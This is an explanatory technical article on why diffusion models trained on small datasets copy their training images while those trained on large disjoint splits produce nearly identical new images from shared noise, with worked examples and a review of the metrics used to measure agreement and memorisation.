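# Memorisation and generalisation in diffusion models trained on disjoint data and sampled from the same noise

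## What does a diffusion model learn, and why might it only copy?

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Two such models can produce nearly the same new image from the same noise, even when their training sets have no image in common. When the training sets are small, the same networks copy their own training images instead, and their outputs differ. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues reported both results, using photographs of faces, in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023). Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli have since reproduced the agreement with UNets and transformers, two common network designs, in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026). The agreement is more surprising than the copying, because the mathematics of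 training predicts the copying.

### Noise, denoisers and the score

Training begins by spoiling images. Take a clean image x, which is just a list of d pixel values, and add an independent random number to each value:

y = x + σz

Here z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every pixel, and σ sets its strength. The image is slightly grainy when σ is small and unrecognisable when it is large. A neural network, the denoiser, takes in y and outputs an estimate f(y) of the clean image. Training adjusts the network to minimise the squared error ‖x − f(y)‖², averaged over images, draws of the noise and a range of σ. Many implementations train the network to predict the noise instead, which is equivalent because subtracting the noise from y gives x.

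Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image y. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, written E[x|y], with each image weighted by its probability given y. At high noise, almost any image could have produced y, so the best guess is a blur close to the mean of the whole collection. At low noise, few images are plausible, so the guess is sharp.

This average also gives the shape of the distribution from which the images come. Write p_σ(y) for the probability density of noisy images at noise level σ. The gradient of its logarithm, known as the score, points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest, and it obeys a simple identity:

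∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x|y] − y) / σ²

The proof starts from the density of noisy images, which is the density of clean ones blurred by a Gaussian, p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) g_σ(y − x) dx. Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ². Dividing by p_σ(y) then turns the integral into an average of (x − y)/σ² over the clean images that could have produced y, which is the right-hand side. Kadkhodaie and colleagues credit the result to Robbins (1956) and Miyasawa (1961).

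A network trained only to clean up images therefore supplies an estimate of the score, (f(y) − y)/σ², and the scores at all noise levels together determine a distribution of clean images. The link is quantitative. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the discrepancy between the true distribution and the model's, is at most

∫ [MSE(f, σ²) − MSE(f*, σ²)] σ⁻³ dσ

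where MSE is the mean squared error and f* is the best possible denoiser. Perfect denoising at every noise level would mean a perfect model of the images. The factor σ⁻³ gives a shortfall at low noise far more weight than the same shortfall at high noise.

Sampling, the making of a new image, is repeated partial denoising. It begins from an image of pure noise, the starting noise, at a σ so large that no trace of a picture would survive it. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, use σ = 80 for images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. To go from noise level σ to a slightly lower level σ′, the simplest rule mixes the current image with its denoised version:

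new y = (σ′/σ) y + (1 − σ′/σ) f(y)

A step from σ = 2 to σ = 1.8 adds nine tenths of the current image to one tenth of the denoiser's output. The sampler then applies the denoiser to this slightly cleaner image, and repeats the process until σ reaches zero. With a more accurate version of this rule, Karras and colleagues needed 35 network evaluations per image on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The sampler adds no randomness after the start, which makes it deterministic. A given denoiser always turns the same starting noise into the same image.

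Other samplers remove more noise than they need to and put some back. In the one that Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe, each step moves the image 1 per cent of the way towards its denoised version and then adds fresh noise, so the noise level falls by only about 0.1 per cent. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) explains that a deterministic sampler carries errors in the learned score through to the final image, whereas injected noise damps them but increases the error from taking finite steps. Injected noise also complicates any comparison between two models, because shared noise, often loosely called a shared seed, then means the same injected noise at every step as well as the same starting noise.

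### The exact minimum of the training loss

So far p(x) has stood for the true source of the images. A training run has only N images from that source, x₁ to x_N, and the best answer for those images differs from the best answer for the source.

Karras and colleagues derive it in an appendix. At a fixed noise level, they rewrite the training loss as an integral over all possible noisy images y, to which each y contributes

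(1/N) Σᵢ g_σ(y − xᵢ) ‖f(y) − xᵢ‖²

Suppose the denoiser may take any value at any y, with nothing tying its value at one noisy image to its value at the next. Then each y is a separate problem, and an easy one, because the expression is quadratic in f(y). Setting its derivative to zero gives

f(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) xᵢ, with wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The exact minimiser is a weighted average of the training images. The weights add up to 1 and depend only on how far each training image is from y. The minimiser is the same conditional average E[x|y] as before, computed as though the N training images were the only images that exist. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) calls it the "empirical optimal denoiser".

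At high noise the weights are nearly equal and the output is close to the mean of the training set. As σ falls, small differences in distance produce large differences in weight. If one training image's squared distance from y exceeds another's by Δ, its weight is smaller by a factor of exp(−Δ/2σ²), which vanishes as σ goes to zero. The nearest training image soon has nearly all the weight, so the denoiser returns that image and each sampling step moves closer to it. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) compares this procedure to nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training data. Hunt and colleagues state that sampling with this denoiser always ends at a training image.

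One dimension is enough to watch it happen. Let each image be a single pixel, and let the training set be −1 and 1. After the common factors cancel, the two weights are proportional to exp(−y/σ²) and exp(y/σ²), and the denoiser becomes

f(y) = tanh(y/σ²)

When y = 0.3 and σ = 2, the point at 1 has about 54 per cent of the weight and the output is 0.075, so the sampler moves towards the middle. At σ = 0.5 the same point has 92 per cent of the weight and the output is 0.83, so the sampler moves towards 1. The sampler moves values close to zero towards zero while σ is above 1. Once σ falls below 1, it moves small positive values up and small negative values down, and they do not return to zero.

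Suppose −1 and 1 are two draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a second model trains on two other draws, −0.6 and 1.4. The second model's exact minimiser is 0.4 + tanh((y − 0.4)/σ²). The best denoiser for the bell curve itself, which both models should approximate, is y/(1 + σ²). At y = 0.3, the two minimisers and this denoiser compare as follows.

| Noise level σ | Exact minimiser for −1 and 1 | Exact minimiser for −0.6 and 1.4 | Best denoiser for the bell curve |
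|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.291 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.020 | 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | −0.600 | 0.297 |

If both models start from 0.3 at σ = 2 and are sampled deterministically, the model trained on −1 and 1 ends at 1, and the model trained on −0.6 and 1.4 ends at −0.6. If both had learned the denoiser for the bell curve itself, they would both end at 0.13, a value in neither training set.

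The same argument applies to images with thousands of pixels. Suppose two models reach the exact minimum on disjoint splits, which are training sets taken from one dataset with no image in common. Each model can return only images from its own split, so the same noise must give two different images. There is no reason for these to look alike unless the splits happen to contain near-duplicates of each other. Better minimisation of the loss therefore cannot produce cross-split agreement, the similarity between the outputs of two such models under shared noise. Something must keep both networks away from the minimum and lead them to nearly the same solution. Mirafzali and Marinescu likewise treat generalisation as a matter of what trained networks fail to fit, and they still count explaining it among the central questions about these models.

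Real networks come close to the copying solution when trained on little data. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared their outputs with those of the exact formula, starting from the same noise. The outputs were very similar, and the training loss had fallen to its theoretical minimum.

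Larger systems copy too. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) found copies in the output of models trained on 300 and 3,000 faces. They also reported that about 1.88 per cent of their random generations from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion passed a similarity threshold above which copying was common. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered 94 training images from Stable Diffusion by a distance test, or 109 counting those they matched by eye. Nearly all of these images had many duplicates in the training data. They recovered another 1,280 images from 16 models that they had trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that extraction on this scale used information from outside the model, such as known captions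 or a searchable copy of the training set.

### Variance, bias and the number of images

Statisticians describe the gap between the columns of the table in terms of model variance and model bias. Model variance is how much the learned function changes when the training sample changes. It is high for the two exact minimisers at low noise. At σ = 0.1, swapping one pair of draws for another changes the output from 1 to −0.6. Model bias is how far the average of the learned function over training samples is from the correct function.

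A model can have low variance and high bias. A denoiser that returned a grey square for every input would have no variance, because any two training sets would give the same result, but it would be useless. Low variance is therefore evidence only that the particular training images no longer matter. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero model variance and explicitly leave out bias for a practical reason. Researchers can estimate variance by training twice on different images, but measuring bias requires the correct denoiser, which nobody has for photographs. A looser definition takes generalisation to be learning features of the source that do not depend on which images are in the training set, and memorisation to be generating training images or close copies of them.

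Inductive bias, which is distinct from model bias, is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the network's design or training procedure. The derivation of the copying formula deliberately left it out by letting the denoiser take any value at any y. Real networks don't have that freedom, because their layers reuse the same few parameters across the whole image and training stops after a finite number of steps. A strong inductive bias lowers variance because it rules out most of the functions that could fit the chance details of one sample. It also raises model bias if the functions it favours don't suit the data.

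Without such help the task looks hopeless, because the number of samples needed to estimate an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (the curse of dimensionality). Mirafzali and Marinescu quote the best rate that any method can guarantee for a broad class of distributions with smooth scores. With n samples in d dimensions, the squared error of the estimated score shrinks as n^(−2/(d+4)), up to logarithmic factors. Halving this error takes 2^((d+4)/2) times as much data, which is a factor of about 6 in one dimension and about 4,000 in twenty. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each, the factor has more than 460 digits.

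Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, reach a similar conclusion by using methods from statistical physics to follow the exact minimiser through the sampling process. At first the path is little more than random motion. It then settles on a broad class of image, and later, at what they call the collapse, on a single training image. Until the collapse, given enough data, the blurred training set and the blurred true distribution are practically the same, and the model behaves as though it had learned the source. The timing of the collapse depends on the ratio of ln N to d. The collapse comes very early unless this ratio is of order 1, which requires a training set exponentially large in the dimension. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the ratio is about 0.0035. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same exponential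 requirement for data made of discrete symbols.

These results are for arbitrary distributions and unconstrained denoisers, but photographs have structure and neural networks are limited in the functions they learn. In the face experiment of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, about 100,000 images per model were enough for the models to generalise.

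## What happens when two models trained on separate images start from the same noise?

Two networks that exactly minimise the training loss on disjoint sets of images must turn the same noise into two different training images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this prediction on photographs of faces, with training sets of 1 to 100,000 images. It held for the small sets but failed for the largest.

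Kadkhodaie and colleagues posted the paper on 4 October 2023 and last revised it on 12 April 2024. The first version used a small network and up to 10,000 face images of 40×40 pixels. The final version used a larger network and up to 100,000 images of 80×80 pixels, so the numbers differ between accounts of the experiment. The award committee of ICLR (2024), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, chose it as one of five Outstanding Papers.

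### The design

The faces came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Each was an 80×80 greyscale image with 6,400 pixel values. Before training, Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed images whose cosine similarity to another image was above 0.95, so that near-duplicates wouldn't end up in both splits. Cosine similarity is 1 when two images are identical apart from an overall scaling of their pixel values. As a further check, they plotted the similarity between each image in one split and its closest match in the other, to compare with the similarity of the generated pairs.

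The filter removed duplicate photographs, but it did not separate people. CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, or about 20 per person, according to the University of Central Florida's dataset page, *CelebA*. Two splits of 100,000 use almost the whole collection, so the filter can have removed at most about 2,600 images. Unless the split was by person, most of the celebrities must appear in both halves. The two networks may therefore have trained on different photographs of the same people, even though their training sets were disjoint.

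Each of the twelve networks had its own training set of N = 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 images. There were two networks for each N, and their training sets shared no images.

Each was a UNet with 7.6 million parameters. A UNet shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, so that it can combine coarse layout with fine detail. This one had three stages in each direction. Each output pixel could depend on a region of 92×92 input pixels, which is more than the whole image. The network differed from most UNets in two ways:

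- Its layers had no additive constants. Engineers call these constants biases, but they have nothing to do with model bias or inductive bias. Without them, doubling the brightness of the input doubles the brightness of the output.
- It did not receive the noise level σ as an input, so it had to work out from the image itself how much noise to remove.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained each network for 1,000 passes through its set, in batches of 512. They added noise to the images with a σ between 0 and 1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They then gave both networks of a pair the same noise and compared the pictures. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, point out that the shared noise included the injected noise.

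### From copies to a shared face

With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of pictures from its own split. The two outputs were therefore different faces.

Pavlova and Wei (2025) studied this kind of copying in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*. They trained the same type of UNet on 10 faces, added a little noise to a picture (σ = 0.1), denoised it, and then repeated both steps. The noise moved a training image by a distance of about 8.1. Each round of denoising brought the image back close to the original, and the two denoised versions were only about 0.3 apart. With faces the network had never seen, the first round ended far from the original, but the second ended close to the first result. Pavlova and Wei conclude that the network had turned the unfamiliar face into one of its ten training images, and that further small disturbances could not move it away.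 Such a stable point is called an attractor. When they repeated the test with a network trained on 100,000 faces, the two denoised versions were much further apart, which is evidence against attractors of this kind in that network.

At N = 1,000, the networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues still produced pictures that resembled a training image but were distorted in some regions. A rough count suggests that exact copying might give way at about this point because the network runs out of storage. A thousand of these faces contain 6.4 million pixel values, slightly fewer than the network has parameters. A hundred thousand contain 640 million, far more than the network could store pixel by pixel. But limited storage explains only why copying stops. Two networks that had run out of storage could still have produced unrelated blurs or different mixtures of faces.

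When each network was trained on 100,000 images, the two made nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the closest images in either network's training set. Pavlova and Wei trained pairs of networks on the same six set sizes and found that pairs with 10,000 images or fewer diverged substantially more than the pair with 100,000, at every noise level they tried.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues summarise the change with two histograms for each training set size N. The first shows the cosine similarity between the two networks' outputs from the same noise. The second shows the similarity between each output and the closest image in its own network's training set. As N increases, the first histogram moves from low values to high ones and the second from high to low, so the generated faces go from resembling training images to resembling the other network's outputs.

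Both histograms are needed. Two copying networks could have agreed with each other if near-duplicates had survived in both splits, and outputs unlike any training image could have been damaged, as some were at N = 1,000. High agreement together with low similarity to the training images rules out both explanations. The histograms don't rule out two networks making the same bad picture, so the evidence against that is how the samples look. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, describe them as "almost identical high-quality images".

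### Why two networks are enough

Comparing a single pair of networks may seem a thin basis for a claim about training sets in general. It works because of a simple identity. Let G₁(z) and G₂(z) be the images that two models make from the same noise z, after training on two sets drawn independently from one source. Let Ḡ(z) be the average image over all the training sets that could have been drawn. Then

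E‖G₁(z) − G₂(z)‖² = 2 E‖G₁(z) − Ḡ(z)‖²

To see this, write the difference on the left as (G₁ − Ḡ) − (G₂ − Ḡ) and expand the square. The cross term averages to zero because the two training sets are independent, and the other two terms have the same average. The expectation on the right is the model variance of the generated images, so half the average squared difference between two models' images estimates this variance without knowing Ḡ. Disjoint splits of one dataset are not fully independent, since an image in one cannot be in the other, but the effect is small for a large dataset. Differences in the networks' random initial weights add to the left-hand side on average, so they tend to make the models appear to agree less.

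When the two models' outputs are nearly identical, the model variance is close to zero, which is what Kadkhodaie and colleagues mean by generalisation. Maillard and Goldt connect this to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's classical result that a perceptron, a simple trainable classifier, has a small error on new data if changing one training example rarely changes how it behaves after training. Kadkhodaie and colleagues changed every example at once, a far more demanding test of stability.

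### Training error and test error

The usual check for overfitting compares a single network's error on its training images with its error on held-out test images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also ran this check, for every N and across the whole range of noise levels.

When N = 1, the network is trained on a single face. Its error on noisy versions of that face falls as the noise decreases. If the input is a noisy version of a different face, the network still produces a version of the training face. Test error is therefore roughly the difference between the two faces, and it stays high at all noise levels.

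Even here the network cannot copy perfectly, because without additive constants it cannot return one fixed image for every input. At best, it could return the training face at whatever brightness fits the input. It would then keep only the noise that looks like a change in brightness, which is one direction out of d. For the 40×40 faces of the first version, d is 1,600, so the noise power would fall by a factor of 1,600, or 32 decibels. The trained network removed less noise than this because it also let some through in other directions, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues trace to an inductive bias towards wave-like patterns.

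As N rises, training error generally goes up, because the network can no longer rely on memorising the exact faces in its training set, and test error generally comes down. At N = 100,000 the two errors are essentially the same at every noise level, so the network does as well on new faces as on the ones it trained on.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues regard cross-split agreement as much stronger evidence than this match, and a small example shows why. For the earlier bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, at noise level σ = 1, the best denoiser is y/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Two worse denoisers, y/2 + 0.1 and y/2 − 0.1, each have an error of 0.51 on new data and practically the same error on any large training set. Both would pass the check for overfitting with identical scores, yet their outputs differ by 0.2 at every input. An average error measures only the typical size of the mistakes,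 so two denoisers with the same error can make different mistakes. To produce the same face, two networks need nearly the same output in thousands of pixels at once, and at each step of sampling, since a small difference at one step can grow over the later ones.

The two comparisons also use different inputs. Training and test errors measure how well the network denoises real photographs with added noise, whereas a sampler runs the network on images it has helped to make. A low error on noisy photographs does not guarantee sensible outputs during sampling.

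Training and test errors can also match when a network denoises poorly. Pavlova and Wei measured how far their network trained on 100,000 images moved noisy faces towards the clean originals. At σ = 0.05 it hardly improved them, and at lower noise levels its output was further from the original than the input was. It did about equally badly on training and test faces. Agreement between two networks doesn't rule out poor denoising either, because they could make the same mistake.

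### Bedrooms and a smaller network

The faces in CelebA are unusually uniform. They are centred and similar in scale, and the same celebrities recur. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on bedrooms from LSUN, a large collection of scene photographs. They again removed images with a similarity above 0.95, reduced the pictures to 80×80 and trained UNets on up to 100,000 images per split. At 100,000, training and test errors were almost identical, and the two networks' outputs again agreed. Rooms vary far more in layout than centred portraits do, so the result is less likely to depend on faces, or on the same people appearing in both splits.

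At N = 100, the networks trained on bedrooms also produced patchworks, pictures assembled from pieces of different training images. Somepalli and colleagues had reported this kind of copying before. A patchwork may not closely resemble any one photograph, so it can seem new when compared with the closest training image, even if every part of it is copied. Comparing two networks helps, because there is no reason to expect patchworks made from two different sets of 100 bedroom images to look alike.

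The first version used a smaller network, BF-CNN ("bias-free convolutional neural network"). It has 21 layers of 3×3 filters and 665,856 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the UNet, and unlike the UNet it never shrinks the image. On faces of 40×40 pixels, it copied training images at N = 1 and N = 10. At N = 100 it produced badly corrupted pictures that matched no training image, and at N = 10,000 the two networks made nearly identical faces. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometric-adaptive harmonic bases*, a poster about the work by Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, gives the thresholds for this smaller network, which is why they are lower than those in the final version.

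The denoising errors also showed the change at N = 100. Test performance improved markedly at low noise levels, giving the curve an odd shape that Kadkhodaie and colleagues interpreted as a sign of the transition. A network can apparently learn to remove slight noise from unseen faces before it can generate a whole face from noise.

They also trained BF-CNN on two sets of 20,000 bedroom images at 32×32 and used a deterministic sampler, which injects no noise. With steps of 1 per cent, the sampler applied the network about 460 times to go from σ = 1 to σ = 0.01. The two networks still generated nearly identical rooms, which were much more like each other than like the closest training images. The networks can therefore agree without sharing injected noise.

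| Images | Network | Largest N | Copies or patchworks | Distorted or corrupted pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 80×80 | UNet | 100,000 | N = 1 to 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
| Bedrooms, 80×80 | UNet | 100,000 | Patchworks at N = 100 | – | N = 100,000 |
| Faces, 40×40 | BF-CNN | 10,000 | N = 1 and 10 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
| Bedrooms, 32×32 | BF-CNN | 20,000 | Not tested | Not tested | N = 20,000 |

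With both subjects and both network designs, the models went from copying their training images to producing matching images as N grew, but the table does not show what determines the threshold. The runs on faces differ in both image size and network, and the values of N are a factor of ten apart. Kadkhodaie and colleagues state that the number of images needed depends on the network, the image size and the kind of picture.

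### Repeats by other groups

Pavlova and Wei have since replicated this result on CelebA with the original UNet design. They then trained networks to output the score instead of a clean image, using two objectives. One compares the output with the score computed from the known clean image. The other, sliced score matching, measures how the network's output changes along randomly chosen directions and never uses the clean image as a target. Both gave similar results, so the agreement between models doesn't depend on the loss that Kadkhodaie and colleagues minimised.

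Maillard and Goldt changed more of the set-up, using a standard UNet that receives the noise level and predicts the noise, together with a widely used stochastic sampler. They repeated the experiment four times on disjoint subsets of CelebA. In each repetition, each network's outputs became less like its training images and more like the other network's outputs as N grew.

Maillard and Goldt's version also controls for training time by giving each network about 200,000 updates, whatever the size of its training set. If each network instead made a thousand passes through its data in batches of 512, one with 100,000 images would get about 195,000 updates and one with 1,000 images only about 2,000. The extra training might then be what makes networks with more data agree. With the number of updates held roughly equal, small sets still led to copying and large ones to agreement, so the difference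 must come from the data.

### Pairs that do not match

The two UNets do not always agree at N = 100,000. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show a case in which they received the same noise but produced different faces, after their paths separated roughly midway through sampling. They write that the convergence "is not perfect". The histogram of cosine similarities also has some spread below 1, the value every pair would have if convergence were perfect.

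Kadkhodaie and colleagues also conclude that the two networks have learned nearly the same score function, which is a broader claim than that they generate the same pictures. Comparing generated pictures tests the networks only on the noisy images that the sampler passes through. Pavlova and Wei tested other noisy images by adding controlled amounts of noise to 200 clean faces and comparing the directions in which two networks, each trained on 100,000 images, moved the result. The directions were very similar at σ = 1, but the similarity fell as the noise decreased, and at σ = 0.001 their cosine was only 0.55. The denoised faces still looked alike, so the networks differed in details too fine to visibly change the picture. Disagreement at σ = 0.001 would also not have affected the original experiment, because the sampler of Kadkhodaie and colleagues stops at σ = 0.01.

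## How are agreement and copying measured?

One measurement would be enough if copying and generalising were simple opposites. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023) describe them as mutually exclusive in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, also argue that a diffusion model cannot both memorise its training data and generalise to new images, whereas a classifier can fit its training examples and still do well on new ones.

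An output can differ from every training image simply because it is damaged. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) finds that a model can keep improving on unseen images while its outputs drift towards its own training set. Researchers therefore need to measure both how similar two models' outputs are under shared noise and how similar each output is to its nearest training image.

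| | Outputs close to a training image | Outputs unlike any training image |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | Both copy the same images, because they share a training set or because near-duplicates are in both splits | The choice of training images no longer matters much, though the shared picture may be a bad one |
| Models disagree | Each copies its own training set | The pictures are new but depend on the training set, or they are damaged or patched together |

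Two models trained on the same small set agree because both come close to the same exact minimiser and so copy the set, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the agreement they found among such models. Using disjoint splits prevents agreement from copying, provided that no near-duplicates remain between the splits. Two good models given different noise would also produce new pictures that disagree, so disagreement is informative only if the models were given the same noise.

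### Cosine similarity and centring

Kadkhodaie and colleagues use cosine similarity for both comparisons. For images x and y, it is

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator multiplies the images pixel by pixel and adds up the products. Dividing by the two lengths removes any overall scaling, so the measure cannot detect a difference in overall strength. Garnier-Brun and colleagues find it useful early in training, when both networks' outputs are small, because it can still detect that the outputs point in different directions.

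A bigger difficulty is that cosine similarity depends on which pixel value counts as zero. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the two-pixel images (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92, even though one is brighter on the left and the other on the right. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel, so that black is −0.5 and white is 0.5, turns the same pictures into (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), which have a similarity of −1.

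The effect is just as large in big images. Suppose that the pixels of each picture have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and let ρ be the correlation between two pictures after subtracting the mean. Their uncentred similarity is then

(0.25 + 0.0625ρ) / 0.3125 = 0.8 + 0.2ρ

Two unrelated pictures therefore score 0.8. A score of 0.95 looks almost perfect but corresponds to a correlation of only 0.75.

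Centring can mean subtracting a constant, each image's own average brightness, or the average picture of the dataset. Faces all have eyes, nose and mouth in roughly the same places, and only subtracting the average picture removes that common pattern.

Some papers describe this step in more detail than others. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call their measure a "normalized inner product" and do not mention centring. They use pixel values between 0 and 1, so without centring even unrelated faces would have a high similarity. This affects what their 0.95 threshold for removing duplicates means, but not their main finding, because they use the same formula to show that agreement rises and similarity to the training images falls.

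Emmerling and colleagues use the same measure and do not mention centring either, but they must have subtracted something from the pixel values first. Faces generated with different injected noise had an average similarity of 0.02. If no pixel value is negative, a similarity that low requires the bright parts of one face to fall almost entirely on the black parts of the other, which cannot be typical of portraits. What they subtracted cannot be inferred from this result. Garnier-Brun and colleagues give the plain formula and report the cosine distance, which is one minus its value. If the formula is applied to pixel values from −1 to 1, a common range for diffusion models, mid-grey is already zero.

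Cosine similarities from different papers are not directly comparable. A useful reference point is the similarity between outputs generated from different noise, measured in the same way.

### Pixel error and decibels

Mean squared error avoids the centring problem, because subtracting the same picture from both images leaves their difference unchanged. It is

MSE(x, y) = ‖x − y‖² / d

where d is the number of pixel values. Half its average over pairs of outputs also estimates the model variance per pixel, by the identity that justified comparing just two networks.

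Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, use this error to measure both agreement and copying. They trained networks of two designs on disjoint halves of FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and gave them the same 512 starting noises. For agreement, they averaged the error between each pair of networks' outputs. For copying, they averaged the error between each output and its closest training image. Both averages are in the same units, so we can compare them directly without choosing a threshold.

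The error depends on the pixel scale, so stretching the range from 0–1 to −1–1 multiplies it by four. It also tends to be lower for blurry images. For the images described above, with a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated images have an error of 0.125, while an image and a flat grey square have an error of only 0.0625. A model that produces washed-out images can therefore seem to match another model's images and its own training images more closely without having learned anything more about either.

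Engineers often express the same error in decibels, as the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(R² / MSE)

Here R is the range of pixel values, and a higher number means a smaller error. With R = 1, an error of 0.01 gives 20 decibels. Kadkhodaie and colleagues report their training and test errors in this form. At a single noise level, the gap between the two is

PSNR(training) − PSNR(test) = 10 log₁₀(MSE(test) / MSE(training))

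A gap of 3 decibels means the error on unseen images is twice as large, and a gap of 0.1 decibels means it is about 2 per cent larger.

To compare image sizes, Kadkhodaie and colleagues average the gap over noise levels from 0 to 1. This gives little weight to low noise, where the exact minimiser outputs something close to a single training image. If noise levels count equally, a gap of 1 decibel confined to σ below 0.1 adds only 0.1 decibels to the average. But the bound on the distance between the model's distribution and the true one gives the most weight to excess squared error at low noise.

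### The scores of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues use a neural network trained for copy detection. The network, known as SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its content. The similarity s(x, y) between two images is the cosine similarity of their descriptions. A pair of outputs x₁ and x₂, made from the same noise, counts as matching if the similarity is above 0.6. The reproducibility score is the share of matching pairs:

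RP = P[s(x₁, x₂) > 0.6]

Zhang and colleagues use 10,000 noises to estimate the share of image pairs whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. That sample is large enough, since the standard error of a share estimated from 10,000 independent trials is at most half a percentage point. Choosing the threshold is harder. Zhang and colleagues note that, according to Somepalli and colleagues, pairs scoring above 0.4 already look very similar.

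They also use a pixel version, the share of pairs whose mean absolute error is below 15 on a scale from 0 to 255. This threshold is about 6 per cent of the range, but the difference can be concentrated in one area. Two 32×32 pictures that differ by half the full range throughout a 10×11 patch, and match elsewhere, would still pass because their average difference is under 14. A picture and a copy made uniformly brighter by 16 would fail.

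For copying, Zhang and colleagues compare each output x with every training image xᵢ and define a generalisation score:

GL = 1 − P[maxᵢ s(x, xᵢ) > 0.6]

Generalisation here means the share of a model's outputs that have no match in its training set. This is a narrower idea than low model variance, because it covers only whether a single model's outputs are new.

Under the 0.6 threshold, two images with a similarity of 0.5 count as different. RP may therefore understate how alike two models are, and GL may overstate how often a model's outputs are new rather than copies of training photographs.

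The size of the training set also affects GL, because more images mean more chances of an accidental match. Suppose a new picture has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given training image. About 0.1 per cent of new pictures would then match by accident with 1,000 training images, and about 5 per cent with 50,000, even if the model's rate of copying stayed the same.

Neither score measures image quality. Two models that always returned the same grey square would have an RP of 1 and probably a GL of 1. The usual quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares summary statistics of generated and real images, so a model can score well by copying its training images. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that the distance was close to its best value when models copied a large share of their training data.

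### The one-third rule

Yoon and colleagues judge copying by comparing two distances. Let d₁ be the distance from an output to its nearest training image and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. The output is a copy if

d₁ / d₂ < 1/3

If an output's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images are 2 and 8, the ratio is 0.25, which is below the threshold of one third, so the output counts as a copy. If they are 2 and 5, the ratio is 0.4 and it doesn't count. Changing the pixel scale doesn't affect the ratio, and the rule allows for some kinds of picture having closer neighbours than others. The one-third threshold has no theoretical basis. Gu and colleagues, who applied the rule to 10,000 outputs per model, describe it as an empirical threshold that matches what people recognise as a copy.

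The rule fails when the training set contains duplicates. An output almost identical to a photograph that appears twice has two very close neighbours, so the ratio is near 1 and the rule does not flag it. This is a serious gap because nearly all the images Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had many duplicates in the model's training data. The rule also misses blends, since a picture halfway between two training images is equally far from both.

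Gu and colleagues build a second measure on top of the rule, which they call effective model memorisation:

EMM = max{N : expected share of copies ≥ 1 − ζ}

They set ζ to 0.1, so the measure is the size of the largest training set from which a given network and training procedure still produce at least 90 per cent copies on average. To estimate it, they train models on sets of increasing size and interpolate between the two sizes on either side of 90 per cent. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose ζ. The measure gives the upper limit of nearly complete copying, so a model trained on a larger set may still copy often.

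### Comparison with a control split

How close a generated image must be to a training image to suggest copying depends on the number of training images. Suppose the training data are numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and a perfect model generates new numbers from the same distribution. If any output within 0.01 of a training example counts as a copy, about 18 per cent of the model's outputs will count as copies when there are 10 training examples, and practically all of them will when there are 1,000.

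To test for copying, Wang and colleagues measure the squared error between each output and its nearest neighbour in the model's training split. They then do the same with a control split, which contains images from the same dataset that the model never saw. A copying model's outputs are much closer to the training split. The two sets of distances should be similar if the model has learned nothing specific to its training images.

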